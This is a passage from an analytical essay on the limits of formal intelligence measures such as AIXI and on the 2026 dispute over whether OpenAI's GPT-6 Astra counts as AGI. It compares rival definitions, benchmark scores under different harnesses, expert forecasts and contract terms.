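People are nowhere near this limit. AIXI could not exist as a program, because no program can calculate K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) points out that this also makes the definition difficult to turn into a practical test. Legg and Hutter describe the human brain as "quite specialised", because much of it processes information from our senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might not score much lower than people.

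A more serious problem is that K depends on the programming language. Chess has a very short description in a language with a built-in command for it. The formal definition requires choosing a reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes each K by at most a fixed number of bits, but each bit of difference doubles or halves a weight. Legg and Hutter knew this could change how agents rank, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

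Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that the effect can be as large as possible. For any version of AIXI, they describe an environment in which its first action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. They can choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight. On that machine, that version of AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

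AIXI can also behave foolishly if its own weights come from a bad reference machine. Leike and Hutter imagine an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to a certain routine, but gives no more rewards once it does anything else. If AIXI starts out giving this environment enough weight, it will follow the routine for as long as it expects the routine to earn a little reward, so it never discovers that doing something else wouldn't end the rewards. This way, Leike and Hutter can make AIXI copy any computable routine, including a terrible one, and score almost as badly as possible on a normal reference machine. They also show that on some machines, doing nothing earns nearly the highest possible score.

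These reference machines are contrived, but it is hard to find a principle that excludes them. We could require that a machine need only a short extra program to imitate a normal one. But the bad machine in the routine example could meet this requirement, since it needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate a normal machine if AIXI is to keep to the routine whenever it expects a reward above 0.01. We would also have to know already which machine is normal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI does better if it explores more. Exploring may help the agent discover its mistake, but its score would still depend on the reference machine.

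Kelvin's two temperature scales give different numbers but put temperatures in the same order, whereas changing the reference machine can change the order of agents as well as their scores. Legg and Hutter's limit therefore comes from a definition, and each reference machine has its own limit.

Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent can do at least as well as people in every environment and better in some, so we can't avoid choosing weights by finding such an agent. For any agent, however stupid, there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else. No machine could do better than people in an environment that rewards only behaving like a person.

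Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes that generality has no meaning until someone specifies the tasks and how much each one counts. He argues that no algorithm can succeed at every task, and that if we include only some tasks, "general" just means competent within a limited domain. The first claim is right, but the second overstates how much the restriction matters. The tasks that people do, or would like done, form a limited domain that includes medicine, plumbing and particle physics. A machine that could do each of these tasks at least as well as people in the same time, and could also do useful things that people cannot, would be more general than we are in a clear sense, however we weighted the tasks.

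### Predictions about what machines cannot do

None of these limits stops machines at the human level, so someone who thinks machines will never match people needs a different argument. Some claims of this kind are easy to test. In 1968, the chess player David Levy bet John McCarthy and others that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. The bet specified a task, an opponent and a date, so Levy could have lost it. He won the deciding match in 1978 against the program Chess 4.7, by 3½ points to 1½. Because the bet was so specific, his win didn't show what computers would do later, and in 1989 he lost all four games of a match against the computer Deep Thought.

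Optimists also made testable claims. According to The Decoder, LeCun gives the example of Marvin Minsky, who predicted in the 1960s that a computer would be the world's best chess player within ten years. Deep Blue did not beat the world champion in a match until 1997.

LeCun's claim that language models will not lead to human-level AI is much harder to test. He said the real world is too complicated for them: "It's just not going to happen." At Davos in January 2026, he and Hassabis both said that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). The claim has no date, so no failure to reach human-level intelligence could prove it. Success might not refute it either, because if a system that everyone considered intelligent combined a language model with other parts, LeCun could credit the other parts. People's standards for success also change.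 Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on Gemini, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. LeCun may still be right, but to make the claim testable he would have to say what counts as a language model, which tasks such models will still fail at, and by what date.

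He has made a more precise argument, which Goldfeder and colleagues repeat. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of being a mistake, then the probability that n tokens contain no mistake is (1 − e)^n. When e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is entirely correct 37 per cent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never is. But this assumes that e stays the same and that the model cannot correct its mistakes. Models now complete some software tasks that take people hours, and often write far more than 10,000 tokens to do so, so either serious mistakes have become very rare or models correct many of them. The formula would establish a limit only if someone could show that neither the rate of mistakes nor the ability to correct them can improve much further.

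Mathematics sets some permanent limits on machines. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a second program that uses H to predict its own behaviour, then runs forever if H predicts that it will stop and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H would be wrong about this second program, so H cannot exist.

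People do not obviously do better. It is easy to write a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Mathematicians have been trying since 1742 to work out whether it would ever stop. If human thinking is computable, some program would give the same answers as a person, so a person who could always tell whether programs stop would show that H exists after all. Majumdar's proof that no computable procedure can reliably certify a system as an AGI would also apply to a human examiner.

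The physicist Roger Penrose avoids this conclusion by denying that human thinking is computable. He argues that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no program they might be running could prove. Most logicians are not persuaded, partly because the argument assumes that mathematicians' reasoning is free of contradictions. In 1950, Turing had already considered the objection that machines have mathematical limits. He replied that people had asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits.

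## What is disputed when people argue over whether AGI has arrived?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Fried (2026), Brockman believes OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), but he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. That Sunday, Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Fortune, 2026). ARC Prize, a non-profit that had just given Astra a nearly perfect score on one of its tests, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

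These people had seen many of the same results. To find out what they disagreed about, we need to know what each would count as AGI.

### Four definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The definition doesn't specify whether "most" work is measured by hours, jobs or wages. A system that could do all the world's office work but no nursing, building or farming might meet the definition if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours.

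Google DeepMind's levels of AGI separate how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do. A chess program can be superhuman but narrow. A general system is "emerging" if it does about as well as an unskilled person on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult. Higher levels require it to match the top 10 per cent, then the top 1 per cent, and finally to outperform everyone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) notes that DeepMind placed leading language models at the emerging level, but that the competent level is closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

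*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a system with a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, mathematics and several kinds of memory, each worth 10 per cent. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories. A model could score 90 per cent without remembering anything from one day to the next, so the separate scores are more informative than the total.

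ARC Prize, co-founded by François Chollet, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

| Definition | What it measures | Does it require physical work? | Does it require learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Ability to do paid work better than people | Unclear | Only where the work does |
| DeepMind's levels | Performance over a wide range of tasks | No | Yes, learning new skills is one of the tasks |
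| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities of a well-educated adult | No | Yes, storing new memories is one of the ten |
| ARC Prize | Efficiency at acquiring skills | Yes, if "any skill" includes manual skills | Yes, the whole definition is about learning |

A system can therefore be AGI by one definition and not by another. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only if AGI was defined by performance, and such definitions often let the person making the claim choose the tasks.

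### Who said that AGI had arrived

The most careful argument that AGI has arrived appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that language models already have general intelligence. They began with a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. An article by Johnson for the University of California describes their three tiers of evidence. The first includes ordinary conversation, the second includes gold-medal performance in olympiads, and the third requires revolutionary discoveries. They held that models had reached the first two, and that few people reach the third. They thought a machine need not be perfect or know everything to count as intelligent, since we don't expect that of a person.

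Philosophers commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* found gaps in this argument. Daniel Story pointed out that the four define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric bias to require a body. They could reply that moving one's limbs is not a cognitive task, but then their definition would already make a body unnecessary, and they wouldn't need the charge of bias. Will Conner objected to their treatment of autonomy. They admit that language models do not form their own goals, but say that intelligence doesn't require this, citing the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked a question.

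An oracle could certainly be intelligent, but it would not be "highly autonomous", as OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the four for slipping from talking about general intelligence to talking about AGI. This matters because a good argument that models have general intelligence may not show that they are AGI.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue mainly that people who say AGI has arrived have redefined the term. They say it originally meant flexible and reliable competence in new situations, and that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of this because developers can train models for the tests. They are right about the benchmarks, but the history is less clear. Mark Gubrud, who used the term in 1997, had in mind systems that could replace human intelligence in industrial and military operations,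 which is close to the economic definitions that the three critics regard as a later change. In March 2026, the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #161 Part 1* that the first person to use the term says we now have AGI.

Huang's claims are much harder to assess. He had said in March that AGI had been achieved. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. In September he gave no definition. Brockman wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. If any of three models with different abilities could mark the arrival, the claim does not depend on any particular ability of Astra's.

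### One model, two scores

The most quoted result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions. A player has to explore each game to work out its rules and its goal. Scores depend on whether the player finishes and how few actions it needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public beforehand and found that people can solve all the games.

Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what information it keeps. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condensed long histories so that Astra could keep using them. The change of harness made more difference than extra reasoning did. At the lowest reasoning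 setting, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter, far above its best score without it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 and lists its score of 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on the same harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score. OpenAI had itself reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing its history tripled its score.

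The two scores suit different comparisons, and neither is the true one. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all alike. The adapter seems better for comparing Astra with people, because people can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. This is a further requirement, and a strange one in a comparison with humans, since we would not test a person's intelligence by making her rely on notes to remember her last move.

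With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here, so this is strong evidence that Astra can learn these games as efficiently as people do. But ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any human skill, and these games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it can't fairly be accused of changing its mind once a machine succeeded.

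Astra's results on office work are weaker. It scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a whole workflow. These scores don't show that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard notes that OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials to have reached AGI.

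### What remains when nobody says "AGI"

Chalmers's method of elimination suggests banning "AGI" and seeing what people still disagree about. They would have plenty left:

| Question | Kind of question |
|---|---|
| How often does Astra make serious mistakes in ordinary work, and can anyone predict when? | Fact |
| Does it get better at a job by doing it? | Fact |
| Does keeping notes count as learning? | Choice of word |
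| Can it build a wall or cook a meal without a robot? | Fact, and everyone agrees that it can't |
| Does a general intelligence have to do physical work? | Choice of word |
| How much paid work could it take over today? | Fact |
| How many jobs will its successors replace? | Forecast |
| Will success in mathematics spread to other fields? | Forecast |

Chen and his colleagues defend language models against the charge of unreliability by saying that people also have false memories and biases. A commenter on Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of her answers might be wrong, while a model's errors are unpredictable. This is a disagreement about facts that researchers can measure. A model's hallucination rate is roughly how often it gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. According to The Next Web, the testing company Artificial Analysis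 found that Astra's rate on a knowledge test was 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor. Astra is much better, but someone who relies on it still needs to check its answers.

The problem remained in late November 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The same blogger, thezvi, writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, based partly on other users' reactions, but such a combination would be very unusual in a person.

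Whether an AI system learns after release depends partly on the facts and partly on what "learning" means. A language model's underlying network generally doesn't change while people use it. But OpenAI says that Astra can keep notes during long coding projects and search its earlier work. Some people would call this learning, and others would compare it to a man with amnesia who keeps a diary. The more useful question is whether Astra improves with experience, which they could test by giving it a job for a month and checking whether it did better in the last week than in the first.

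The evidence about jobs is mostly too old to settle much about Astra. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, for example, cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2025 estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Alberto, in *GPT-6 Astra*, suggests that a model's effect on the real world is now the only test worth having. But that effect also depends on prices, laws and how quickly companies adapt, so a small effect would not show that the model lacks ability.

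Gary Marcus, one of the three critics who replied to Chen, argues in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that developers can generate unlimited problems in mathematics and computer code and check the answers automatically, but cannot do this for military strategy. If he is right, models should improve much more slowly where developers cannot check answers automatically. Astra's scores of 97.6 per cent on a very hard mathematics test and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench fit this pattern, but the tests may also differ in difficulty for other reasons.

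Marcus has also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about ten tasks that AI might do by the end of 2027. One is to watch a new film and follow its plot. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, quotes a description that rates four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as requiring experts, and four as a stretch for the most proficient humans. Before Astra's release, Marcus said he would be surprised if it could do even five of them.

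Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but now appeals to these harder tasks. Marcus and Brundage agreed on the tasks in 2024, before that definition appeared, so Marcus did not invent them to exclude Astra. But Forrester is right that the tasks set a different standard. Failing a task that only the most proficient humans can do would not show that Astra falls short of a well-educated adult.

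One disagreement that is hard to put in the table is whether a machine's intelligence depends on how it produces its answers as well as on what it says. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, argues that it does, because a machine that looked up its replies in an enormous list covering every possible message could converse perfectly without being intelligent. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the opposing view to functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mind is what it does. Some of this dispute is factual, because how a machine works affects how it will cope with new situations. If the two sides agreed about all of that and still disagreed about whether Astra really understands anything, no benchmark could settle the question, but an employer would not need the answer to decide whether to use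 Astra.

### How definitions move forecasts

In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines people's predictions, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. For the first, a single system has to pass a typed Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn to play an old Atari game. For the second, it has to pass a harder Turing test, answer questions in many academic subjects, write computer programs and assemble a complicated model car. Some of the four-year gap is therefore probably due to how long forecasters expect it to take for robots to handle objects well enough to assemble the car.

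The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026, and their median date for AGI was 2050. The survey defined AGI as a system that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in a single occupation would delay AGI in this sense.

The experts' median date of 2050 also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and they gave that a median chance of 80 per cent. Together, these figures imply only about a 40 per cent chance of such agreement by 2050. The public's 2028 and the experts' 2050 are answers to different questions, so the gap between them does not show that experts are 22 years more pessimistic.

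Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change experts' forecasts. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which experts predicted that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but that labour would not be fully automated until 2116. A machine that could do every task in a job could presumably do the job, so it is hard to see why full automation would take another 69 years. The experts may have imagined single tasks in one case and whole professions in the other. Forecasts may therefore differ even when people expect the same thing to happen and define it the same way.

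### When the word itself matters

A contract can make a lot of money depend on whether AGI has arrived. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and some of its rights used to depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. According to press reports, the two companies agreed in 2023 to define AGI as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. This definition has little to do with intelligence, but it could be applied using ordinary accounting. Under a new agreement in October 2025, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so.

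The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, so declaring that Astra is AGI would not end them. A fixed date seems a much better basis for a contract than a word whose meaning the parties might dispute in court.

The word has less effect in law. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that American reviews of new models before release are voluntary and that Europe has no such check. The Next Web (2026) adds that no regulator certifies AGI. OpenAI restricted some of Astra's abilities because the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems, and the company did not have to decide first whether Astra was AGI. Legislators could likewise base rules on particular abilities.

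The word "AGI" is more likely to influence investors. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and sells the chips that train its models, which is why Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. An incentive is a good reason to ask for a definition and evidence, neither of which Huang gave, but it doesn't make a claim false.

### Drop the word, define it or watch who defines it?

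Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general and want to drop the term "AGI". They say a useful definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they argue that each of the main definitions of AGI fails at least one of these tests. For example, they consider a definition based on what humans can do inconsistent because it isn't really about generality. This is mostly an objection to the name. A misleading name doesn't prevent a clear definition, since biologists can define the guinea pig even though it is not a pig and does not come from Guinea.

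Dropping "AGI" helps when someone describes what Astra can do, but renaming the field's goal would probably move the dispute to the new name. If the proposed replacement, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", caught on, people would soon disagree about which tasks are important enough to count and how quickly a system has to learn them.

The second proposal is to agree on one definition. The one from Hendrycks and colleagues is a good candidate because it lets anyone see which abilities a system lacks. But no equivalent of the International Astronomical Union exists to adopt it, and people want the concept for different purposes. An economist studying wages has little use for a score that ignores the cost of running a system, while somebody worried about dangerous machines may want a definition that gives an early warning. A single definition could still work very well for a particular contract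 or survey.

The third proposal, from Aguilera Briones, is to examine who sets the definition. The proposal draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are "essentially contested". Gallie imagined a championship without a final score, in which each team's supporters value a different style of play and insist that their team are the true champions. The supporters understand one another, and no further facts about the matches would settle the argument, because calling a team the champions praises it as well as describing it.

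AGI resembles these concepts in some ways. Calling a system AGI credits its makers with a great achievement, and those who define it value different things, such as usefulness, breadth and quick learning. But Gallie also thought that the rival sides must all recognize a shared example. Chen and his colleagues treat human beings as the obvious example of general intelligence, while Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are general at all. Aguilera Briones claims only that more evidence about machines may not end the argument, not that AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions.

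The resulting procedure first rates a definition as low, partial or high on five points: whether it provides a test, requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, specifies whom to compare the system with, and stays the same over time. It then records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check it, and who can change it. Aguilera Briones does not combine the results into a single score, because that would hide the disagreements.

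For Astra, the second part gives clear reason to be wary of Huang and Brockman, who announced the verdict themselves and whose companies stand to gain from it. ARC Prize does better because it published both scores, but it also writes the definition, designs the test and decides when to replace it. One weakness of the procedure is that Aguilera Briones chose and scored all the definitions alone, and nobody yet knows whether other people would give the same ratings. An employer also can't use the procedure to find out whether Astra will do a job properly.

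These proposals suit different situations. Someone who wants to know what Astra can do should drop the word "AGI" and ask about the specific task. People writing a contract or a survey need one definition, with a test and a date. If money or legal duties depend on the verdict, whoever gives it shouldn't profit from the answer.
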